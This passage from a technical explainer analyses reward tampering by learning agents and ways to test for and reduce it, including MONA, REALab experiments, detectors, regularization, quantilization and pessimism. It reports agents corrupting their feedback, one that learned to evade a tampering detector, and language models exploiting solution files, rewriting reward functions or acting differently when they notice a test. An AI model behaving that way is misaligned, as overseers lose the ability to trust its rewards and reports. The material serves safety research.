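| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
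| Try the short path | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short path | 10 | 0 |

A standard agent barges, while an agent that protects the person's position and uses the fixed-state stand-in takes the long path. The second agent can still respond to changes it didn't seek. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, but it earned 0.9 under a corrected reward function that subtracts 11 points for barging.

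Now suppose the designer divides the state incorrectly. The person's coordinates are in $Z$, but a learned network also has a feature for "the path is clear", which the designer has left in $S$. When the planner imagines barging, the coordinates stay fixed while the feature changes. If the planner consequently gives the agent a probability $q$ of getting through, the barging plan scores $10q$:

| Predicted chance of getting through, $q$ | Score of barging | Score of the long path | Choice |
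|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | long path |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | long path |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | barge |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | barge |

The threshold is 0.1, because barging loses 1 point by the protected score and can gain 10. If the short path were worth 1,000 points, the threshold would fall to 0.001. So a designer who freezes the right variable by name can still leave a leak through any feature that partly encodes it.

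The opposite mistake makes the agent less useful. If the designer protects the condition of the whole path, the agent also leaves a fallen branch in place and earns 1 point instead of 10. The researchers acknowledge that this boundary is hard to draw in real settings, and that deciding what to protect is partly an ethical choice.

Even a correct division removes only the incentive to change the protected variable. The agent may still change it as a side effect, just as a TI-ignoring agent may walk across a parameter tile. The researchers tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of users and ten types of articles, where recommendations made users more interested in whatever they saw. They protected the users' preferences but let the system earn the users' loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three stand-ins slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy,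 and added less than 15% to training time.

The drift continued, however. Even random recommendations caused some of it, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method is safe only for *stable* variables, meaning those that undirected behavior is unlikely to harm. The paper suggests that an isolated implementation of a reward function may qualify. A reward model that keeps learning from the agent's users seems less likely to qualify, because undirected behavior could shift it, just as even random recommendations caused drift.

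The same simulation shows the effect of a partial cut. It rotates learners among environments, the remedy from the prisoner's dilemma experiment. Each learner returns to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, so rotation weakens the incentive without removing it. In the recommender, rotation slowed learning and drift at first, but later made the system more accurate and increased drift above what it would have been without rotation.

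### The price, and what foresight buys back

An agent with a path-specific objective gives up the 9 points that barging would add, as intended. A myopic agent can also give up reward that the designer wants. In a 2016 match, top players first thought move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo was a blunder, and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have given the move low approval, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

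*MONA* gives two theorems about good approval. If the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, choosing the best single action in every state is optimal, so a myopic agent loses no reward. If it equals the future reward of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, an expert who always turns left might earn 10 points, but would earn 12 by turning right once and then continuing as usual. The agent turns right and earns at least 12.

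Both theorems measure success by the reward function that defines the approval. If that function is flawed, approval based on perfect foresight will have the same flaw. In the invented Camera Dropbox case, an approver that correctly forecast the best observed total would give 1.84 for blocking the camera and 0.94 for going straight, so the myopic agent would block the camera. The researchers avoided this by computing approval from a corrected reward function that gives −1 for every box after the first. A designer who had such a function could use it directly as the reward. In practice, the theorems support relying on an overseer who both understands the intended task and forecasts well.

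The experiments suggest that the overseer doesn't have to be very good. In the coding task, approval ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, but MONA still produced the better programs. In Camera Dropbox, with a well-chosen horizon, the agent performed well without blocking the camera even when the approval had large errors. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, although it hacked less often than with very noisy approval.

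A learned approver is a harder test because a designer can't compute approval from a known solution in most real tasks. In a pilot with learned approval, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* attributes the limited results to agents that didn't optimize the task well enough, not to a return of hacking. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that hasn't learned to push one box reliably has had little chance to learn the longer sequence of moves that hacking requires.

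## Test a trained agent for a leftover incentive

A tester can check whether a trained agent still has an incentive to tamper by increasing the reward it would get by tampering, leaving the task unchanged, and seeing whether it tampers more often. The rate of tampering alone isn't enough to tell, because an agent with an incentive may never have learned how to tamper, and one without an incentive may tamper often by accident.

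### Count the accidents

The test needs a definition of tampering that doesn't refer to the agent's motives. In REALab, Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. The threshold can't be zero, because noise in the physics simulation causes small differences even when nobody touches the blocks.

Outside a simulator, someone has to measure the true number separately, which can be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the program that calculates the firm's profit so that it reports too much. The owners could discover this by selling everything and finding, for example, that holdings recorded at $1 million fetch only $10. But regular sales would lose money, so the owners could afford this check only occasionally.

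The next step is to measure how often an agent with secure feedback crosses the threshold by accident. The rate was 6% in Unlock Door but 1% in Seek-Avoid, so each task needs its own baseline. When Uesato and colleagues penalized the secure agent for tampering in Unlock Door, its rate fell to 2% and its return hardly changed, so some of the accidents were avoidable. An unusually careful agent could therefore have a small incentive to tamper and still stay below 6%.

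The penalty came from a neural network trained to detect tampering. A further experiment shows why the tester should keep the measurement out of training. Uesato and colleagues first tried the detector on a standard agent it hadn't seen before, and it missed no tampering episodes. When they then used it to penalize a standard agent during training, that agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

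### Raise the payoff and keep the task

In a simulator, the tester can change the payoff without moving a single apple or block. If $d$ is the true feedback and $c$ is the corruption, the agent receives

$$d + s\,c.$$

At $s = 0$ the feedback is secure, at $s = 1$ the register works as usual, and at $s = 10$ tampering adds ten times as much reward. The tester should use the unscaled corruption $c$ to decide what counts as tampering. Otherwise a bump that shifts the reading by 4 points would count as tampering at $s = 3$ but not at $s = 1$, although the agent did the same thing.

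Uesato and colleagues did not vary the payoff in REALab. The results for two agents might look like this:

| Payoff scale $s$ | Clumsy agent | Agent with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 12% | 6% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 100 | 12% | 41% |

At the usual payoff, the agent with the leak looks safer. A rate that rises with the payoff is better evidence of an incentive than a high rate, because the incentive $\varepsilon G - C$ grows with the payoff. Accidents depend on where the blocks stand, how much the agent explores and how well it steers, and the payoff changes none of these directly. The rise may not be linear, because an exact planner switches abruptly once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $C/G$. The average over many episodes rises more gradually if some registers are close to the agent's route and others are far away. The tested payoffs should therefore cover several orders of magnitude.

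A flat line is informative only if the test can detect an incentive to tamper. To check this, the tester trains an agent without the fix, using the same payoffs. For an agent that learns from approval without decoupling, $\rho$ is 1, so training favors tampering once the corruption gap exceeds the approval gap. If the approval gap is 1 and tampering makes the corrupting state 20 percentage points more likely, the agent should start to tamper when the offset exceeds 5. If it never does, tampering may be too hard to discover in this environment, and a flat line for the agent with the fix is little evidence that the incentive is gone.

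The line can also rise without a leftover incentive, because large payoffs can make training unstable and a badly trained agent bumps into more things. The standard agents in REALab collected returns on a scale about 300 times the usual one, and Uesato and colleagues attribute the 20-point differences between their runs to this. To check for instability, the tester can flip a coin at every step to decide whether to multiply the corruption by $s$ or $-s$. The feedback is then about as noisy as before, but tampering gains nothing on average. If the rate still rises, instability explains at least part of the increase.

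This test finds leaks in $\varepsilon$ but can miss a leak in $\lambda$. To find a leak in $\lambda$, the tester has to vary the size of the correction instead.

### Why adaptation is evidence of a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides the causal basis for the test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it goes right, it finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that knew this would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

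The mouse also adapts to the ice, aiming for the side away from the cheese if slipping becomes more likely than not. To test whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues imagine cutting the link between position and cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about position only as a means of getting cheese.

A tester can treat the reward parameter in the same way, by changing what the diamond tile does to the parameter, retraining the agent, and checking whether its route changes. The tester then cuts the parameter's effect on the observed reward and repeats the comparison. If the agent no longer responds to the tile, it was visiting the tile for the reward. An exact TI-ignoring agent takes the same route throughout. A TI-considering agent avoids a tile that would change its later behavior, so for this design the tester should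 vary only how much reward the altered function gives.

Retraining matters because a finished policy may be unable to adapt. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch on the cooler when the room is cold, although the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues say that most trained reinforcement-learning policies are similarly unable to adapt, so they count the training process as part of the agent. If the tester changes the payoff only after training, even a standard agent that carries registers around all day may not change its behavior.

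The test can find a path that a causal influence diagram leaves out. Kenton and colleagues reconsider the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. If the predictions come from past clicks, the recommender's policy adapts to its influence on people's opinions, even though the diagram has no path from those opinions to the reward. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules for variables other than the agent's decisions don't adjust to one another.

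*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their method can find an agent in one model and none in an essentially identical one, depending on which rules the modeler represents as variables. It proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. A continuous measure is also more useful for a leak, since the designer needs to know at what payoff the agent starts to tamper.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) suggest another test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent still acts. In the gridworld, a standard agent makes a two-step detour to the diamond tile to get 36 points instead of 28. If the tester flips the parameter whatever the agent does, going straight earns $14 \times 3 = 42$, and the agent skips the detour. A TI-ignoring agent whose shortest route crosses a tile still crosses it, because the flipped parameter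 was only a side effect. Inferring intentions this way requires an agent that adapts optimally and changes its behavior only to gain utility, which a trained network may not do.

### Change the parameter inside the model

Each REALab run took 8 hours or more on two specialized processor cores, so retraining at every payoff is expensive. For an agent with a learned world model, the tester can instead change how the network represents the reward parameter:

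1. Record the network's internal state in pairs of situations that differ only in the parameter.
2. Average the differences between the two states. This gives a direction that stands for the parameter.
3. Add this direction to the internal state while the planner scores a fixed plan, and see whether the score changes.

Step 3 is necessary because a network can represent something without using it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built such a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The direction distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six language models they studied, but it hardly predicted whether a model would write that it was being tested. Adding the direction changed what the model wrote in most of the models where they tried it, but at high strengths one model returned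 empty answers. A tester should therefore also add random directions of the same size, and stay below the strength at which the agent's ordinary work gets worse.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a similar intervention by Anthropic, in which steering a model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. We would expect this if the model had used that representation to earn reward.

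### Four standard errors and two training runs

Suppose the secure agent tampers in 6% of 5,000 episodes and the agent under test in 8% of another 5,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{5000} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{5000}} \approx 0.0051,$$

or about half a percentage point. The difference of 2 points is about four standard errors, which would normally be convincing.

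But this calculation accounts only for random variation between episodes, and results also vary between training runs. Uesato and colleagues trained most designs twice, and the tampering rates of the two runs differed by up to 3 points. If each design's runs are 3 points apart, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.1 points. With two runs per design, the difference between two designs also has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the 2-point difference is less than one standard error. Running more episodes wouldn't reduce this error, because they would come from the same four trained agents.

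With so few runs, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors, or about 9 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 12- and 14-point reductions from decoupling are large enough, but the 6-point gap between DA-QL and the secure agent isn't, so it is unclear whether DA-QL has any incentive left. A tester would need about 18 runs of each design to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

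An average can also hide a rare failure. In the two-state example, Uesato and colleagues found that each run settled on either the desired action or the corrupting one. If one run in ten learns to tamper, two runs will both look safe 81% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring the chance that they all look safe below 5%. The tester should therefore report every run separately and calculate the effect of the payoff within each group of runs that share a random seed.

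### Payoffs for language models

A tester may not need to retrain a language model, because the prompt can describe a new payoff. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the payoff test, in which five models played Wordle and two puzzles. The models had access to files that contained the solution and a bug they could exploit. Some prompts only told the model to win, while others promised rewards and punishments or said that the model would be replaced if it lost. The hacking rate hardly changed, and for Claude and Gemini it fell as the stakes rose. In most cases, it increased with the difficulty of the game.

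This is weak evidence against an incentive. The prompts raised the payoff for winning honestly as well as for winning by a hack, so they didn't isolate the gain from hacking. Each model also played only 30 games per prompt type. At a hacking rate of 30%, the difference between two prompt types has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The size of the numbers in a prompt can also affect a model's behavior when it shouldn't. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the units of the payoffs, which had no consequences for anyone, changed one model's cooperation rate by as much as 0.636. The five models' cooperation rates often changed in opposite directions. A tester can check for this by multiplying the payoffs for working and tampering by the same factor. This leaves $C/G$ unchanged, so any change in the tampering rate must have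 another cause.

Language models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

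A test can also miss tampering that is rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which language models, after training on tasks that were increasingly easy to game, rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of held-out trials. The review considers this weak evidence about ordinary use because the training was artificial. But if a model tampers in one episode out of a thousand, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no tampering.

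### From the test to longer tasks

An agent that passes at one payoff may still tamper at a higher one or in a longer episode. For an otherwise exact planner, a pass shows only that the leak is no larger than the test's $C/G$. In the earlier 100-step example, tampering takes 2 steps and raises the reward from 1 point a step to 10. With those rewards, an agent with a leak of up to 0.0123 can pass a 20-step test, but a leak of 0.0023 is enough to make the agent tamper in the full 100 steps.

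The tester can make up for the short episodes by raising the payoff:

| Altered pay per step in a 20-step test | $C$ | $G$ | Largest leak that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 162 | 0.0123 |
| 50 | 2 | 882 | 0.0023 |
| 491 | 2 | 8,820 | 0.00023 |

The 50-point test has the same threshold as the 100-step task, and the 491-point test adds a tenfold safety margin. The tester can raise the offset for decoupled approval in the same way. If the supervisor's approval gap is 1 point, a pass with an offset of 10 points suggests $\rho$ is below 0.1, and a pass with an offset of 100 points suggests it is below 0.01.

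This extrapolation assumes that the leak stays the same. A reward predictor that was never trained on a reward of 50 points may underestimate it, and the agent would then pass the test even though it might tamper for 10 points a step in a longer task. Longer episodes can also lead to states where the leak is larger, or to easier ways of tampering, which lower $C$. Kumar and colleagues expect more capable agents to find tampering easier, so a pass may not carry over to the next version of the agent.

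Even a very high payoff in the test can't rule out tampering that loses the agent nothing, because any positive leak makes such tampering worthwhile. To look for such a leak, the tester can split the agent's route into two equally long branches, each crossing a switch. One switch raises the rewards that the future reward function gives, and the other lowers them. An exact TI-ignoring agent has no reason to prefer either branch, while even a tiny leak favors the switch that raises rewards. Errors in the network's scores can also favor one branch, so the tester should swap the switches at random and repeat the choice at many different forks.

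## Make the design tolerate a small leak

Tests can show that a leak is small, but not that it is zero. The design therefore needs a margin, so that an agent with a small leak still has no reason to tamper. A planner tampers when its leak $\varepsilon$ exceeds $C/G$, the tampering cost divided by the tampering gain. The designer can raise this threshold by increasing the cost or reducing the gain. Other remedies weaken the agent's search so that it doesn't always pick the highest-scoring plan.

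We can compare these remedies on the earlier 100-step example. Tampering takes 2 steps and raises the reward from 1 point per step to 10, so $C = 2$, $G = 882$ and the threshold is 0.0023.

### Distance and penalties

Tampering takes more steps if the reward process is farther away. If the agent needs 20 steps to reach it instead of 2, $C$ rises to 20 and $G$ falls to 720, so the threshold rises to 0.028. In REALab, Kumar and colleagues' 3D environment that stores feedback in movable blocks, designers can put the blocks in less accessible places or have the feedback program check several registers for tampering. Such barriers help only until the agent finds a faster way around them, and they are hard to build around an assistant's user.

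The designer can also subtract a penalty $P$ whenever a detector notices tampering. If the detector catches a share $d$ of attempts, the cost rises from $C$ to $C + dP$. But the agent can choose how to tamper, so the method with the lowest threshold decides. With a penalty of 100 points, two methods might compare like this:

| Way of tampering | Steps | Share caught | $C$ | $G$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
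| Fast and conspicuous | 2 | 98% | 100 | 882 | 0.11 |
| Slow and inconspicuous | 6 | 1% | 7 | 846 | 0.0083 |

The penalty raises the threshold for the conspicuous method fiftyfold, but the agent's actual threshold rises less than fourfold.

To count fully, a penalty must also remain in the altered function. If it doesn't, a planner gives it only the weight $1-\varepsilon$ that it gives to the current function. This hardly matters when the leak is small, but a standard agent, which has a leak of 1, wouldn't count the penalty at all.

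### A detector that the agent learned to evade

Uesato and colleagues tested a detector on this hardest case, a standard agent in the Unlock Door task. The detector had learned from labeled episodes of standard agents and of agents with secure feedback. While the new agent trained, they penalized it in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering. They also ended the episode when this probability exceeded 0.5, so that the agent couldn't make up for the penalty by tampering further.

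The detector missed no tampering in the earlier check on an unseen standard agent, and it ended 98% of all episodes. But the agent that trained against it tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so undetected. That agent's mean true return was 1.2, compared with 14.8 for the agent with secure feedback.

Without the detector, the standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes, compared with 84% with it. The standard agents' rates varied by 20 points between runs, so this difference is too small to show that the detector increased tampering. But the detector clearly failed to prevent tampering, despite its perfect record on the unseen agent. That agent had never gained anything by evading a detector, so testing on it didn't show how the detector would perform against an agent that had.

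The agent took longer to learn to tamper with the detector in place. Uesato and colleagues point out that a designer could misread such a training run. If the detector catches tampering early on and the agent later learns to evade it, the alarms stop and the tampering seems to have ended.

The same detector did reduce accidents by the agent with secure feedback, which had no reason to look for the detector's blind spots. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a design that removes the incentive to tamper, although they didn't train a decoupled agent with the detector. An agent with a small leak would gain only $\varepsilon G$ from a blind spot, instead of $G$.

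They also suggest using the detector only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent. This keeps the detector out of the training signal, provided that engineers don't keep retraining until an agent passes. If one tampering agent in ten happened to evade the detector, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance that at least one passed.

### An approver trained against tampering

In the earlier decoupled approval example, an approval gap of 1 point and a corruption of 10 gave a threshold of 0.1 for the query-action correlation $\rho$. If the supervisor marks tampering down by another 4 points, the gap grows to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.5.

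Uesato and colleagues used such an approver in the Seek-Avoid task, where the agent collects rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. They trained the approver with a penalty for tampering, which they could calculate because the simulator records both the true and the observed reward. In Unlock Door, the approver had ignored tampering. The share of episodes with tampering was:

| Agent | Unlock Door, approver ignores tampering | Seek-Avoid, approver penalizes tampering |
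|---|---|---|
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 1% |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 3% |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 1% |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 1% |
| Secure feedback, no approver | 6% | 1% |
| Standard agent, no approver | 78% | 68% |

The approval agents in Seek-Avoid also did the task fairly well, with mean returns between 10.0 and 14.4, compared with 14.1 for secure feedback.

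The two columns come from different tasks, so on their own they don't show that the approver caused the difference. But in Seek-Avoid, Uesato and colleagues also tried approvers that ignored tampering. Those approvers often tampered, and so did the agents that learned from them. The researchers therefore credit the approver that penalized tampering, but they are cautious about how it helped. It may have removed the incentive to tamper, or only made tampering harder to discover, in which case an agent that explores more could still learn to tamper.

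Outside a simulator, a designer has no complete record of true and observed rewards to calculate the penalty from. A supervisor also can't mark down tampering they don't recognize, so the threshold stays at 0.1 for a new method of tampering.

### Caps and short horizons

A cap on the reward per step limits the gain from tampering, and so does a horizon that ends before most of the gain arrives. Both can also make useful work look worthless. Suppose the agent could spend 10 steps learning a better method, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn 3 points per step. Over 100 steps, learning the method earns 270 points instead of 100. The table gives the threshold for an agent doing its ordinary work, and whether a planner under the same limit would learn the method:

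| Limit | Threshold $C/G$ | Learning the method, compared with ordinary work | Learns it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0023 | 270 to 100 | yes |
| Reward capped at 2 per step | 0.020 | 180 to 100 | yes |
| Reward capped at 1.1 per step | 0.20 | 99 to 100 | no |
| Planner counts 20 steps | 0.012 | 30 to 20 | yes |
| Planner counts 10 steps | 0.028 | 0 to 10 | no |

Here the cap is the better choice, because the useful plan yields a moderate reward for a long time, while tampering yields a large reward at every step. A short horizon suits tasks where the useful rewards arrive quickly. A designer who shortens the horizon also has to guess how long the fastest way of tampering takes, which is the same problem that arose for myopic objectives.

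The cap has to be somewhere the agent can't change, such as the planner's code. If it is part of the reward function, tampering can remove it.

The cap must also be close to what honest work can earn. If the task turns out to be harder than expected and the agent earns only 0.2 points per step, a cap of 2 still lets tampering multiply its reward by ten. The threshold is then $0.4/176.4$, or 0.0023 again. A reader's comment on the forum post *when to use quantilization* describes a similar effect with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If they only need to reach a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can teach normally and still expect to reach it, but weak teachers still have a reason to teach to the test.

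### Random choice and regularization

An exact maximizer switches abruptly from working to tampering when the leak crosses the threshold. *Softmax choice* makes this switch gradual. The agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. With one working plan and one tampering plan,

$$P(\text{tamper}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(C-\varepsilon G)/\tau}}.$$

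At $\tau = 1$, the agent tampers 12% of the time with no leak, half the time at the threshold, and 99.9% of the time with a leak of 0.01. The threshold hasn't moved, but the agent now sometimes tampers below it. If there are 1,000 ways to tamper and one way to work, the agent tampers 99% of the time even with no leak, because the tampering plans are only slightly worse and far more numerous.

A *base policy* solves the problem of numbers. This is a trusted source of behavior $\pi_0$, such as a record of what people do. *Regularization* toward it subtracts a penalty for deviating. A common penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent maximizes

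$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This makes $\log \pi(y)$ equal to $\log \pi_0(y) + R(y)/\tau$ plus a constant, so that

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}.$$

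This is softmax choice weighted by the base policy. Dividing a way of tampering into a thousand variants no longer matters, because only their combined base probability $p$ counts. If all tampering plans score the same and so do all working plans, tampering becomes more likely than working when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{C + \tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{G}.$$

For $p = 0.0001$, the threshold is 0.013 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.11 at $\tau = 10$. The stronger penalty also makes the agent less likely to choose rare but useful plans. If the base policy finds a plan worth 20 extra points 1% of the time, the regularized agent almost always chooses it at $\tau = 1$, but only about 7% of the time at $\tau = 10$. A large enough gain still outweighs the penalty. If the altered function gives 1,000 points per step, the threshold at $\tau = 10$ falls below 0.001.

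The agent must choose its action at random. *When to use quantilization* points out that if the agent instead adds a bonus for common actions to each score and takes the action with the highest total, it can still settle on a single harmful one.

### Recent results on trusted policies

Researchers have mostly tested regularization against flawed rewards in general, not against small leaks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate. The penalty keeps the agent near the behavior on which the reward was trained, but it also limits what the agent can learn. The paper instead penalizes large policy gradients, which steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. *iADD* (2026) reports the same trade-off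 in experiments with image generators, where a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation but the variant without it performed better.

The right strength also differs between tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used a penalty on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Separate searches led to a weight of 0.005 in a traffic simulation and 0.06 in a glucose simulation.

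Sometimes no penalty weight works. Opryshko and colleagues found no suitable weight for any run in Rocks and Diamonds. They found one for 0% to 60% of runs in Box Moving and 0% to 30% in Tomato Watering, depending on the version of the penalty. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the trusted policy earns 80 points, a better policy earns 100 at a distance of 2 from it, and tampering earns 980 at a distance of 5. With a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of distance, the better policy beats the trusted one only if $100 - 2\tau > 80$, so $\tau$ must be below 10. It beats tampering only if $100 - 2\tau > 980 - 5\tau$, so $\tau$ must be above 293.

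With a small leak, the same penalty can work. A planner with a leak of 0.01 scores tampering at 106.8 instead of 980, so any penalty weight between about 2.3 and 10 makes it choose the better policy. A weight just below 10 tolerates leaks of up to about 0.036, 16 times the original threshold. Capping the reward at 1.2 points per step also helps, because tampering then earns at most 117.6, and weights between 5.9 and 10 work even for a standard agent. Opryshko and colleagues scored every policy they compared by its return under the observed reward, which corresponds to a leak of 1. Their negative result therefore doesn't rule out regularization as a second defense behind a nearly complete cut.

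### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the gain. It ranks the actions from a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best 1% of what the base policy would do.

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base policy. Restricting the choice to the top share $q$ sets the probability of most actions to zero and divides the others by $q$. No action's probability can therefore exceed $\gamma(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost is

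$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A $q$-quantilizer's expected cost is thus at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. If the cost is 1 for plans that tamper and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of tampering. If the base policy tampers with probability 0.0001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer tampers with probability at most 0.01. This bound holds for any leak and any gain, even if every tampering plan scores above every honest one.

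For example, suppose an agent samples 1,000 plans from the base policy, with about a 10% chance that at least one of them tampers. If the leak makes tampering score highest, a maximizer tampers whenever the sample includes such a plan, so about 10% of the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of plans tampers about 1% of the time. With 100,000 sampled plans, the maximizer almost certainly tampers, while the quantilizer's probability is still about 1%.

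The base policy must be safe, because a quantilizer can tamper up to $1/q$ times as often as its base policy does. In Unlock Door, even the agent with secure feedback corrupted the register in 6% of episodes. A quantilizer based on that agent, with $q = 0.1$, could do so in up to 60%. With $q$ at 0.06 or less, the bound allows tampering in every episode.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose tampering requires two particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each with probability 0.01. An agent that quantilizes complete plans with $q = 0.01$ tampers at most 1% of the time, but one that quantilizes each action separately can tamper every time, because each tampering action can fill the top 1% at its step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions in finite MDPs and gives an efficient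 algorithm for computing the policy, but it assumes a form of independence between the harms of different steps. A scheme whose steps are harmful only in combination would violate this assumption.

According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among the strategies that keep losses this low. *when to use quantilization* restricts the advantage to cases where the hidden part of an action's value can only be a loss. If hidden losses are limited, maximizing may be better, and if hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only imitating the base policy gives a guarantee. The post adds that quantilization suits only tasks where a modest improvement over the demonstrator is enough, and that experiments are still needed to find out whether important tasks are like this.

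### Pessimism

A leak can also reflect uncertainty about what produces the reward. Suppose the agent gives probability $\varepsilon$ to a signal model, in which tampering earns 980 points, and $1-\varepsilon$ to a task model, in which it earns 98. Averaging the two gives tampering the same score that a planner with a leak of $\varepsilon$ would give it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the average with a worst case.

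Their agent ranks its world models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level $\beta$, such as 0.95. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these models predicts, and follows the policy with the highest score. Working earns 100 points in both models, so it scores 100. Tampering scores only 98 while the task model is in the set, and the agent keeps it there until the signal model's own probability exceeds 0.95. The agent therefore tolerates a leak of up to 0.95, instead of 0.0023.

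This works only if the leak appears as a disagreement between models. If a single network has blended both predictions into one score, the agent has no minimum to take. Training several networks may not help, since they can all learn the same leak from the same tampered records.

Because a pessimistic agent avoids experiments, Cohen and Hutter let it defer to a mentor, which can be a person or a known safe policy. It defers with some probability when it thinks the mentor might earn much more than it would, and always when its own worst-case value is zero. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

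Their safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has never happened. For each such event, the agent considers a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before $E$ occurs. If the model is among those the agent keeps, any plan that causes $E$ immediately scores zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

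$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world model, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the zero-reward model relative to the true one. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act first for a while can make $w(\mu)$ much larger.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the models can represent whether $E$ has happened. The mentor may still cause $E$, so people must trust the mentor not to. The ideal agent also requires far too much computation to build, and Cohen and Hutter leave practical approximations to others.

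For reward tampering, the condition that $E$ has never happened is the most restrictive. If the log already contains 20 tampered steps, the theorem doesn't cover tampering of that kind. The theorem also applies to welcome new events, not only harmful ones. An agent that has never visited the user's tile may refuse to go there, so the mentor should make the first visit.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on the tampering threshold | How it fails |
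|---|---|---|
| Greater distance | raises $C$ and slightly lowers $G$ | the agent finds a shorter way |
| Detector with a penalty | raises $C$ for tampering it catches | the agent learns to evade it |
| Approver trained against tampering | widens the approval gap | the approver doesn't recognize a new method |
| Reward cap | lowers $G$ | it hides large improvements, and protects little if honest work earns far less than the cap |
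| Short horizon | lowers $G$ | the agent ignores slow but useful plans, and may still have time for a quick hack |
| Softmax choice | none, but the switch becomes gradual | the agent sometimes tampers without a leak |
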